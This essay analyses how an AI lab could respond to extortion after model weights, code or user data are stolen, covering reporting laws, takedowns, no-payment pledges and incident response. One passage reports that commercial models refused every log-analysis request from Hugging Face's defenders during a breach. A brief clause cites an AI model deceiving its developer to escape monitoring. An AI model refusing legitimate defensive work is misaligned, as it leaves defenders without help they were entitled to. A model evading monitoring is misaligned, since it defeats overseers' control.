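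Britain already bars its government departments from paying ransoms, according to Taylor Wessing's *The UK's plans to tackle ransomware*. In January 2025 the Home Office proposed three further measures: a payment ban for the public sector and critical infrastructure, a scheme to prevent other payments, and compulsory reporting of attacks. Under the prevention scheme, a private company would have had to tell officials before paying, so that they could block a payment that broke sanctions.

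The ban on ransom payments has survived, but the government seems to have dropped the requirement to give advance notice of payments. On 3 December 2026, the Cabinet Office announced in *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware cyber attacks* (2026) that hospitals, schools, councils and infrastructure operators would be banned from paying. Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, found no mention of advance notice in the announcement or the minister's statement to Parliament. Medium and large organisations would report attacks within 72 hours of discovery and again after 28 days, and would disclose a payment only after making it.

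None of this is law yet, but the government intends to include it in the National Security Bill. It is unclear whether the ban would cover an AI lab. Britain has classed data centres as critical infrastructure since 2024, but the government plans to tell the affected organisations privately and not publish a full list.

### For and against a general ban

A general ban on paying extortionists would address a problem that no single victim can solve. A company that pays gets whatever protection the money buys, but the crimes its payment finances mostly harm others. The Cabinet Office argues that a ban would remove the reason to attack. Extortionists would also find a ban easier to believe than a company's own promise not to pay.

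Experts doubt that Britain's narrower ban will deter many attackers, because most attackers take whatever victims they can find. The list of victims it covers is also secret, so attackers can't tell whom to avoid. A government spokesperson did not answer when Martin asked how the ban would deter such attackers. This objection supports a wider ban, because attackers would know that a ban covering every company applied to their victim.

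Other objections apply to both kinds. TechRepublic's *UK Plan to Ban Ransomware Payments Moves Forward* cites the attack on Synnovis, a British pathology company, which delayed a blood test and contributed to a patient's death. It also reports that negotiators at the security company Sygnia warned that some attackers would turn to more aggressive or personal threats, and notes that a ban doesn't affect attackers who don't want money. If a company paid illegally, the extortionist could also threaten to reveal the payment.

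The Synnovis objection is the strongest, but it concerns locked systems. Paying to keep stolen data private doesn't get a hospital's laboratory working again. If such a payment lowers the chance of publication by only about ten percentage points, as Resilience's figures suggest, forbidding it would do little harm to most victims. The case for a general ban is therefore stronger for suppression payments than for payments for decryption keys, and a government could ban one without the other.

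Model weights may be an exception. Delaying their publication by a few months could give defenders time to fix the flaws a stolen model would help criminals exploit. A complete ban on payments would prevent a government from approving one for that purpose. A licensing system could allow it, but Britain has dropped the mechanism through which officials would have learned of a private payment in advance.

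### Reporting an attack or a payment

Since May 2025, Australia's Cyber Security Act 2024 has required businesses operating in Australia with a yearly turnover above 3 million Australian dollars to report a ransom or extortion payment within 72 hours. This would include a large foreign lab with enough business there. The duty also covers payments made on a company's behalf, such as by a negotiator. A victim that refuses to pay doesn't have to report under this rule.

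A broader US rule, under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, is awaiting approval. It would require companies to report serious incidents to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours of reasonably believing they had happened, and ransom payments within 24 hours. Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* on 10 November that the final rule had been under White House review since 1 October, a year after its legal deadline. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA.

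Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) describes the rule as covering a broad range of companies in 16 sectors. Information technology is one of those sectors, though AI is not, and the 2024 draft would have included most larger information technology companies. Many commenters asked CISA to narrow the rule, so a lab can't be certain the final version will apply to it.

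A lab that works for the US government may also have duties under its contracts. Defence contracts commonly require a report within 72 hours, and *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026) describes rules that would extend that deadline to other contractors holding sensitive government information.

In the United States, listed companies must also tell investors about material cybersecurity incidents, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, added this requirement in 2023 as Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form on which listed companies announce major events. A company must file within four business days of deciding that an incident is material, and it may not delay that decision unreasonably. The filing must describe the incident's nature,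 scope and timing and its likely effect on the company, but can leave out technical details that would hamper the response.

This rule has mattered more for weight theft since Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. Google's parent company and Meta were already listed, but both earn most of their money from advertising, so they could more easily argue that losing one model was immaterial. Anthropic sells access to its models, so the theft of its best one would almost certainly be material. The theft of an old model might not be if free models had already surpassed it.

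SEC staff stated in 2024 that a company that pays a ransom must still assess whether the incident was material and, if it was, report it. A listed lab can therefore pay to keep stolen weights private, but it can't lawfully keep a material theft secret.

The US attorney general can postpone the filing by up to 30 days if disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety, and can extend the delay. A lab with dangerous weights might qualify. But the FBI, which handles the requests, expects a company to submit one as soon as it decides the incident is material.

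Extortionists have already tried to use the rule as leverage. In November 2023, before the rule took effect, the ransomware group ALPHV complained to the SEC that MeridianLink, a software company it had attacked, had not reported the breach. American banking associations cited this tactic in 2025 when they asked the SEC to repeal Item 1.05.

### When the theft of weights is reportable

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these include "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" (exfiltration means copying data out of a system), but only if this "results in death or bodily injury". An extortionist who has copied a model and is still negotiating has probably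 injured nobody, in which case the lab need not report the theft.

The law's shorter deadline for emergencies has the same gap. Developers must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But under the weights clause, a theft that hasn't yet hurt anyone is not a critical safety incident, however dangerous the model is. Read literally, the 24-hour duty therefore doesn't apply to the theft when a warning would be most useful.

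The law's other definitions would rarely make a theft of weights reportable. One covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which can include more than a billion dollars of property damage. But the model itself must have done something such as carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight, so a person stealing weights worth a billion dollars doesn't meet the definition. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If the model had helped to copy itself, the theft could be reportable under this definition even if nobody was injured.

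New York came close to having a stricter rule. The version of the RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 covered "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of model weights, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. The event had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", but nobody had to be hurt. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor had negotiated an amendment with lawmakers. The replacement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), adopts California's wording, including the condition that the theft "results in death or bodily injury".

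In Europe, the main document is the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which helps developers show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives the exfiltration of model weights as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach. Signatories have five days to report such a breach to the EU's AI Office, or two if the model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral have signed the code, but Meta refused.

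| Rule | Must the theft have injured someone? | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | 15 days | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act as first signed | No, but it had to show an increased risk of critical harm | 72 hours | Replaced |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Yes | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | No | 5 days | Applies to companies that signed |

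Requiring an injury spares the states reports about harmless incidents, such as an employee opening a file without permission. But officials may then learn of a theft only when it is too late to prepare for the model's misuse. The first version of New York's law handled trivial cases better, because it required a report only if the theft had increased the risk of serious harm. Both states keep incident reports out of public records, so a lab could report a theft without alerting the extortionist's other potential buyers.

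The state laws do restrict what a lab can say after a theft. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their models. A large developer must also publish a safety framework that covers how it protects unreleased weights, and under the RAISE Act it can be fined for breaking it. If a developer promises in its framework to tell the government about stolen weights, New York can enforce that promise even though the law itself requires no report. The maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to IRMI, which publishes guidance on insurance and risk. Only New York's attorney general can sue under the act.

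### Stopping publication

A court can order an unidentified extortionist not to publish stolen files. Ireland's health service obtained such an order in May 2021, after the ransomware group Conti stole patient data. The health service later went back to court to identify people who had handled some of the files on VirusTotal, a site for checking suspicious files. In 2023, the Australian law firm HWL Ebsworth sent a similar order to the hacking group ALPHV, which replied with an obscenity.

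Such orders are still useful because newspapers, web hosts and search engines usually obey them. They could work better for model weights than for patient records, because most people would have to rent chips to run a frontier model. If cloud companies refused to run a stolen model, far fewer people could use it. But an order from an American or European court would do little against a provider in a country that tolerated the theft.

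To get an order, the lab needs a legal right that the extortionist is violating. Trade secret law fits best. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, a US federal law of 2016, protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, provided the owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. Closed weights easily meet the first condition. A defendant might cite the break-in to dispute the second, but a theft doesn't prove that the lab's measures were unreasonable.

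The act allows courts to award damages and forbid use of the secret. In extraordinary cases, a judge can have property seized without warning its owner. This could help against an employee who took the weights home on a disk, but not against an unknown hacker abroad.

Publication weakens a trade secret claim because widely known information is no longer secret. In 2004 a California appeals court rejected an order against posting DeCSS, a program that unlocked films on DVD, because it had already spread widely online. The lab could still sue the extortionist for damages. It would also have a reasonable claim against a company that started selling access to the model within days of the leak, knowing where the weights had come from. But the longer the files circulate, the harder it is to stop people who merely downloaded them.

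Copyright doesn't depend on secrecy, but it may not cover weights. American law protects only works with a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 in a case about a computer-generated picture. Engineers choose a model's design and training data, but an automatic procedure sets the weights. A lab could argue that those choices are creative enough, or that the weights are part of a computer program. Lawyers disagree about both arguments. The EU also protects databases that took substantial investment to compile. That right probably wouldn't help an American lab, because it is limited to makers based in Europe and doesn't cover investment in creating new data.

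A copyright notice can get stolen weights taken down even if the copyright claim is doubtful. An American website avoids liability by removing material promptly after a notice, so it has little reason to examine whether copyright covers weights. The person who posted the material can object, and the site may then restore it after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues. A lab that knowingly makes a false claim can owe damages. Careless notices can also take down legitimate projects, as happened after the Claude Code leak.

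Copyright claims are stronger for source code than for weights, because human programmers have usually written at least part of the code. If the thief publishes the weights together with the lab's own code, the lab can base its takedown notices on the code. It can also use the code to support subpoenas to identify a leaker, like those Take-Two requested over Grand Theft Auto VI, which depend on a copyright claim. If someone replaced the lab's code with their own, the lab would have only the weaker claim to the weights. Takedown notices also do little about files shared through BitTorrent.

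### A demand that arrives on a Monday

Suppose an American frontier lab receives a demand at 9:00 on Monday 7 December 2026. The extortionist proves he has the lab's newest model and gives the lab 48 hours to pay. The lab is listed in New York, does business in Australia and has signed the EU code. On Wednesday it decides the theft is material.

| Date | What happens or falls due |
|---|---|
| Monday 7 December, 9:00 | The demand arrives and the lab confirms the theft. It has no fixed deadline for calling the FBI, but an early report would reduce any sanctions penalty |
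| Wednesday 9 December, 9:00 | The extortionist's deadline. A request to delay the stock market filing should reach the FBI today |
| Thursday 10 December, 9:00 | Notice to a European data protection authority, if the thief also took personal data that puts people at risk |
| Saturday 12 December | Report to the EU's AI Office. If the lab paid at the Wednesday deadline, its Australian payment report is due by 9:00 |
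| Tuesday 15 December | Form 8-K, four business days after Wednesday's decision |
| No date | California and New York, as long as nobody has been injured |

The pending American infrastructure rule would require another report on Thursday morning, 72 hours after the lab confirmed the theft. If the lab had paid, its 24-hour payment report would be due at the same time. If Britain's planned rule applied to the lab, it would also require a report on Thursday and another on 4 January.

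The extortionist's deadline falls before any deadline set by law. The lab could pay on Wednesday without having told any authority, but it would then be relying solely on its own advisers' assurance that the recipient was not under sanctions. It could ask a court for an emergency order on Monday or Tuesday, but the application might reveal the theft unless the judge agreed to seal it.

Unless the attorney general delayed the filing, investors would learn of the theft by 15 December, whether or not the lab had paid. An initial delay of 30 days would move the filing to 14 January.

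Now suppose the lab discovers on Monday 4 January that someone has used the stolen model in an attack that injured people. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January, so the lab must report to New York by Thursday 7 January. Its report to California is due on Tuesday 19 January, six weeks and a day after the demand. If more people are in imminent danger, the lab must alert an appropriate authority by Tuesday 5 January.

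## Response policies a lab could adopt

A lab may have only 48 hours between an extortionist's first message and the deadline, so it should choose a policy before any theft. Coveware writes that first-time victims are strongly prone to loss aversion, which makes them feel losses more than equal gains. It adds that they have trouble accepting that an unlikely outcome could happen to them. Directors in that state may overpay for a promise that reduces their risk only slightly.

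A lab has at least six policies to choose from and can combine most of them.

| Policy | What it needs in order to work | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| No-payment commitment | Thieves who know about it and believe it before they attack | Thieves who have another buyer or don't want money |
| Case-by-case decisions | A good estimate, within days, of what paying would change | Extortionists learn that a big enough threat may bring money |
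| Negotiating only to gain time | An extortionist who thinks the lab might still pay | He sees through it, or sells the files while he talks |
| Early public disclosure | Reliable knowledge of what the thieves took | The files themselves do the damage, and not the news of the theft |
| Reward for catching the extortionists | Someone who knows them and is willing to talk | States, people working alone, and any threat that matures quickly |
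| Handing the decision to government | Officials with the authority and staff to decide in two days | Nobody has agreed to take the role |

### Case-by-case decisions and talking without paying

A lab that decides each case on its merits has to forecast what a particular criminal will do. Coveware describes a case in which its own forecast was wrong. In January 2020 it was dealing with a group that used Dharma, a type of ransomware whose users were fairly predictable. The group stopped replying, and Coveware told its client that the group was unlikely to return. Several weeks later the group came back and said a virus had made its whole team ill. Coveware thought this was a poor excuse, but reconsidered when the COVID-19 pandemic spread, because it had evidence that the group was Chinese.

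If a lab decides case by case, extortionists also learn that it is open to persuasion. In one model in *Ransomware Negotiation*, an attacker can get at most what the data is worth to the victim or what the victim can pay, whichever is less. A frontier lab can pay a great deal, so an extortionist has good reason to demand a large sum and exaggerate the harm he could do.

A lab can refuse to pay an extortionist and still talk to them. American hostage policy has made this distinction since 2015, when President Obama kept the rule against concessions but made clear that it did not rule out communication, as Khaw explains in *Hostage negotiations with terrorists*. Talking can reveal what the extortionist has, give police leads, and take up time while the stolen weights lose value.

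A well-known commitment not to pay makes it harder to stall an extortionist, because stalling works best on someone who expects money. The extortionist may still talk in the hope that the lab will break its word. The lab should word the commitment so that it doesn't obstruct the police, who sent Vastaamo's extortionist 0.1 bitcoin to see where it went.

A lab that negotiates with an extortionist needs a negotiator it can trust. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Cybersecurity executive who helped hacking victims arrested on federal extortion charges*, reports the arrest in October of a man whose career was advising organisations on ransom demands. The case may be linked to the FBI's investigation of ShinyHunters. The charges are unproven, but a dishonest adviser could tell an extortionist how frightened the victim is and how much it would pay. This risk is smaller for a lab that has already ruled out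 payment.

Letting the government decide whether to pay would take into account the harm to outsiders that the lab's own calculation leaves out. But officials would have to accept the role in advance and keep people on call. The US Treasury can license a payment to someone under sanctions, but a licence doesn't mean the payment is wise. An extortionist might also demand more if he thought a government was paying.

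### Coinbase's $20 million reward

Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, combined three of these policies in May 2025 by refusing to pay, disclosing the theft and offering a reward. Criminals had bribed support agents overseas to copy data about less than 1% of its monthly users. According to Coinbase's *Protecting Our Customers* (2025), the criminals got names, addresses, images of identity documents and account balances, but not passwords or access to customers' funds. They wanted the data to pose as Coinbase staff and trick customers into sending them cryptocurrency. They then demanded $20 million from Coinbase in exchange for covering up the theft.

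Coinbase put the same sum into a reward fund for information leading to the attackers' arrest and conviction. The company emailed affected customers on the morning of the announcement, listed what the attackers had and had not obtained, and promised to reimburse customers who had fallen for the trick.

Seven months later, police in the Indian city of Hyderabad arrested a former Coinbase support agent. Armstrong thanked the police and wrote that this was "another one down and more still to come" (The Week, 2025), but he did not mention the reward. The person arrested was also a suspected insider, not one of the people who had made the demand. Fortune (2025) had reported in May that nobody had definitively identified them, although clues pointed to a loose network of young English-speaking hackers. It is unclear whether Coinbase has paid out any of the $20 million reward.

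Coinbase paid $311.2 million for reimbursements and legal costs in 2025, more than 15 times the ransom it refused to pay, according to its annual report, reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *Coinbase Global, Inc. 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2026). The company had promised to reimburse only customers who sent money before the announcement, and paying the ransom would not have recovered that money. Paying could have spared Coinbase the reimbursements only by helping it hide the theft from customers, which would probably have been illegal.

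A reward suits a theft by a loose group or an insider, because other people are likely to know about it. However, a reward that depends on a conviction is slow. A Finnish court convicted Kivimäki three and a half years after he made his first demand, and stolen weights would be nearly worthless by then. A lab might do better to reward information that lets police seize the copies before anyone publishes them. Police should decide who receives the money, because otherwise a thief's accomplice could claim it and the lab would in effect be paying a ransom. A large private reward could also tempt amateurs to accuse the wrong people.

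### Why a commitment has to be known and believed

*To Bargain or Not To Bargain* (Lapan and Sandler, 1988) uses game theory to work out when a government would want to commit in advance to never negotiating with terrorists. A lab deciding whether to promise never to pay extortionists faces a similar choice. Refusing to pay after a theft may save the lab money, but a no-payment policy can deter theft only if thieves know about it and expect the lab to follow it.

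Suppose an attack costs the attacker c and succeeds with probability s. He thinks the lab will pay a ransom R with probability b, and he can make V from the files in other ways. The attack is worth trying if:

s(bR + V) > c

A commitment not to pay lowers an attacker's estimate of the chance that the lab will pay. For example, an attacker might consider spending $300,000 on a theft with a 2% chance of success, planning to demand $50 million. If he thinks the lab is 40% likely to pay, his expected ransom is $400,000, so he goes ahead. If the commitment cuts his estimate to 4%, his expected ransom falls to $40,000 and he gives up. But if he could also sell the weights to a foreign government for $20 million, his expected income would rise by $400,000, and the commitment would not stop him.

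A commitment not to pay should therefore protect users' conversations more than weights, because few buyers would pay millions for conversations. Attackers also have to learn of the commitment before they invest in an attack. *Dynamics of targeted ransomware negotiation* treats a targeted attack as an investment, and an attacker who has already made that investment may as well send a demand. Thieves who collect credentials from thousands of organisations don't choose a victim until they are inside, but the commitment may still persuade them to spend their time on another organisation.

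Most evidence about commitments to refuse concessions comes from kidnapping. RAND's *Why the U.S. Swaps Prisoners but Doesn't Pay Ransom* (2014) traces the American policy to a president's answer to a question, given while terrorists in Sudan were holding two Americans, that the government would not give in to blackmail. The kidnappers heard this on the news and hours later murdered the two Americans and a Belgian official. A RAND study in the 1970s found little correlation between governments' negotiating policies and later kidnappings. In *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, Jenkins found that most newer research also casts doubt on whether refusing concessions deters kidnappings.

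New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* counts 225 American hostages since 2001, compared with 148 from Italy and 143 from France. One can't infer much about deterrence from these totals without knowing how many citizens of each country were in dangerous places. *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, by Brandt, George and Sandler, estimates that winning concessions encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries. Both findings could be right, because paying can attract more kidnappers even if refusing doesn't stop those who also want publicity.

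Refusing to pay ransoms was hard on hostages. New America reports that more than three-quarters of the 130 Westerners kidnapped by al-Qaeda and its affiliates went free, but only two of the eight Americans did. Refusing to pay a data extortionist probably sacrifices less, because payment can free a hostage but buys only a data thief's promise not to release the data.

### How a lab could make its promise credible

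Governments, too, have broken promises not to give in to extortion. In the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran, partly to free American hostages. Extortionists will expect a frightened company to break its promise as well, so a lab needs to make doing so slow or expensive.

The board could publish a resolution that bars every executive from paying to suppress stolen material and that requires 30 days' public notice to repeal. The board could still repeal it, but a new model's stolen weights would lose some of their value to an extortionist during the wait. The delay would be less effective against someone holding stolen user conversations, which stay sensitive.

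Insurance terms could make it more expensive for a lab to pay a thief not to publish its weights. A policy could exclude such payments and withdraw cover for lawsuits if the lab pays. Insurers advise clients to keep their policies where a thief can't read them, but a lab would want a thief to read this one, since it gives the lab a reason not to pay. The effect would be modest, because a company with billions in the bank can do without the insurer's money.

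A joint pledge not to pay could be stronger, because one lab's payment would encourage attacks on the others, giving them a reason to enforce the pledge. Each lab could deposit money with an independent trustee and lose it if the lab paid an extortionist. In the earlier example, a lab that stood to lose $700 million from publication should pay at most $70 million to reduce the risk of publication by ten percentage points. A $70 million deposit would remove its financial reason to pay anything. The trustee would need access to each lab's accounts after a theft, because the pledge would have little effect if labs could pay secretly. The pledge would also have to cover suppliers such as Mercor.

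A lab's promise not to pay extortionists works if they think payment is unlikely enough that they would rather spend their effort elsewhere. The lab does not have to prove that it would refuse in every case.

### If publication could kill people

The strongest case for paying concerns a model that could help someone kill large numbers of people. Under the payment inequality, paying makes sense if the ransom and any further demands cost less than (p − q)L, the cut in the chance of publication multiplied by the harm. Suppose publication would do $100 billion of harm, counting everyone and not just the lab. Cutting the chance of publication by ten percentage points would be worth $10 billion, and cutting it by a tenth of a point would be worth $100 million. Paying almost any ransom that criminals have ever demanded then seems to make sense under the inequality.

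One reply is that other people may have copies, and a payment influences only the person who receives it. If three others have the weights and each has a 20% chance of publishing them, the chance that none of them publishes is 51%. Cutting the extortionist's own risk by ten points then lowers the total risk by only about five points. With ten other holders, it lowers the total by about one point. The benefit falls to zero only if another holder is certain to publish, and a one-point reduction in the risk of a $100 billion loss is worth $1 billion, so this reply weakens the objection but doesn't defeat it.

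The effect on later thefts is a better reply, because it grows along with the harm. Let g be the increase in the chance of an equally bad leak later because this payment financed or encouraged other thieves. The condition becomes:

R + F < (p − q − g)L

If g is larger than p − q, the right-hand side is negative, and no ransom is low enough to justify paying, however terrible publication would be. At the midpoint of Resilience's range, data leaks after 35% of payments. At that rate, if later victims also paid, g would exceed ten percentage points once a payment caused about 0.29 extra thefts of equally dangerous models.

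The 64% to 87% rise estimated for kidnappings suggests when paying a weight thief might do more harm than good. If labs could otherwise expect one such theft in the next few years, the same rise would add 0.64 to 0.87 thefts, and paying would increase the total harm. If they could expect only 0.2, it would add at most 0.17, and paying would still reduce the total harm. Weight thieves may not respond to money as kidnappers do, and a secret payment would encourage fewer people until someone revealed it. Whether to pay therefore depends on how common such thefts would be, which nobody knows.

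Paying may only delay publication of the weights, but a delay could save lives if defenders used it. For example, if software makers need six weeks to fix the flaws that a stolen model would help criminals exploit, a six-week delay could prevent most of the harm, even if the extortionist then broke the promise not to publish. However, the lab might get the same six weeks without paying by drawing out the negotiations, and paying would achieve little if nobody had told the software makers to hurry.

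The objection still holds in one narrow situation, when the lab has confirmed that the extortionist has the complete weights, investigators have good reason to think that nobody else does, defenders need a short, known time to prevent most of the harm, and stalling has failed. The closest example would be an employee who copied the weights that morning and hasn't yet passed them on. Even then, if police know who the employee is, an arrest may be quicker than a payment.

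A lab that wrote an exception for threats of mass harm into its commitment not to pay would be telling extortionists which models to steal and what to claim about them. It would do better to promise never to pay and to report any such threat to the government immediately. Officials might then decide to pay with public money, and extortionists who foresaw this would be harder to deter. But officials can weigh the harm to everyone, and they have options a company lacks, such as help from intelligence agencies and foreign police.

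### What published plans cover

Tech Policy Press (2024) describes a plan from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, for responding to incidents involving AI models already in use. The plan's four stages are preparing, monitoring, executing the response and recovering. Its tools include blocking users, limiting how often they can query a model, switching off features and withdrawing the model. These all work through the developer's own service, so they would have no effect on a stolen copy. The article mentions ransom payments only when describing a reporting law, and gives no advice on answering a demand.

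The same article found in December 2024 that the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI lacked clear, detailed plans for incidents after a model's release. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026), an industry framework, treats data incidents and model incidents separately and covers staff roles and response playbooks. A lab could add an extortion plan to that structure. Some labs may already have a confidential extortion plan, which would help their staff but not deter extortionists.

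### The first hours, days and weeks

The lab should choose one person in advance to take charge when a demand arrives. The team needs a way to communicate outside the company's email and chat, because the intruder may be reading them. The person in charge saves the messages, calls the police and asks the extortionist for proof, and nobody else replies to the extortionist.

Containment should start before the proof arrives, because the intruder may still be copying files. Staff save the logs, close the intruder's way in, and then replace passwords and digital keys. If they replaced the passwords and keys first, an intruder still inside could steal the new ones.

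Investigators will probably want an AI model to help them read the logs. According to the law firm Allens (2026), commercial models refused every such request from Hugging Face during its breach because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. A frontier lab has its own models but may have to take the affected systems offline, so it should keep a model ready on separate machines and check beforehand that this model will analyse an attack.

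The next steps depend on what the thieves took.

| | Model weights | Source code | Personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hours | Ask for the numbers at random positions in the file. Tell the government what the model can do | Ask for files that the lab picks. Replace every key that appears in the code | Ask for records that the lab picks. Start working out whose data it is |
| First days | Give makers of important software access to the model so they can find and fix flaws. Ask cloud companies to watch for copies | Search the code for flaws and fix the worst. Warn customers whom the files name | Set up a helpline, then tell people which of their conversations the thief has |
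| Following weeks | Watch the lab's own service for attacks that someone developed on the copy. Ask websites to remove copies | Replace any test questions that leaked. Send takedown notices that name exact copies | Get copies removed from websites and search results. Help people who receive demands |

In all three cases the lab should notify regulators within the legal deadlines and tell other labs on the first day how the intruder got in. It should do this even if it is reluctant to share the details with competitors, because an intruder who got in through software that many labs depend on, as TeamPCP did, may already be inside another lab.

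When the stolen data is model weights, working with software makers to fix flaws in their products matters most. The lab should begin this work even if the extortionist seems willing to wait, because it will fix real flaws even if he never publishes the weights.

How soon a lab should tell the public also depends on which files were stolen. Users whose conversations were stolen need to know quickly so they can protect themselves. Announcing a theft of weights gives most people nothing to act on and may attract other buyers, so in that case the lab could tell officials and software makers within hours and, if the law allows, wait a few days to tell the public.

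The announcement should list what the thieves took, what they did not take and what the lab doesn't yet know. Coinbase's first statement covered the first two well. If an extortionist says he has deleted the files, the lab should report only that he says so. The lab should also state that it has not paid and will not pay, since future extortionists may read the announcement.

### Who decides when a supplier loses the data

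By default, the company that receives the demand decides whether to pay, even if the secrets belong to someone else. ShadowByt3$ asked first Nintendo and then TinyPulse for money, and either could have paid without the other's consent. Nintendo told Kotaku only that it was working with the supplier "to address the issue". Klue's customers still faced extortion after the purported payment to Icarus.

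A lab's contracts should require each supplier to report a suspected theft within a day, share its logs, and let the lab speak to the police and to the lab's own users. They should also ban the supplier from paying to suppress the lab's stolen data. A flat ban is more practical than a right to be consulted, because a supplier with hundreds of customers can't follow hundreds of different instructions before an extortionist's deadline.

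The supplier may reasonably want something in return. Refusing to pay could ruin a small company while protecting a large lab's reputation for never paying, so the lab should offer to share the cost of notices, lawsuits and support for victims. The Coinbase theft led to a dispute of this kind between Coinbase and TaskUs, the outsourcing company that employed the bribed agents. A law firm filed a complaint over the theft about two weeks after Coinbase disclosed it. Weiss (2025) reports that Coinbase wanted the court to combine the case with other lawsuits over the theft, while TaskUs opposed this and asked the court to dismiss the case.

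Some decisions will still be urgent and disputed. The contract should give the lab the final say over its weights, unreleased data and users' conversations, because the lab promised to keep them safe. The supplier should decide about its own staff records and business files. If the thieves demand a single price for an archive containing both kinds of data, the ban on payment should apply to the whole archive, since the supplier could not pay for its own files without also paying for the lab's.
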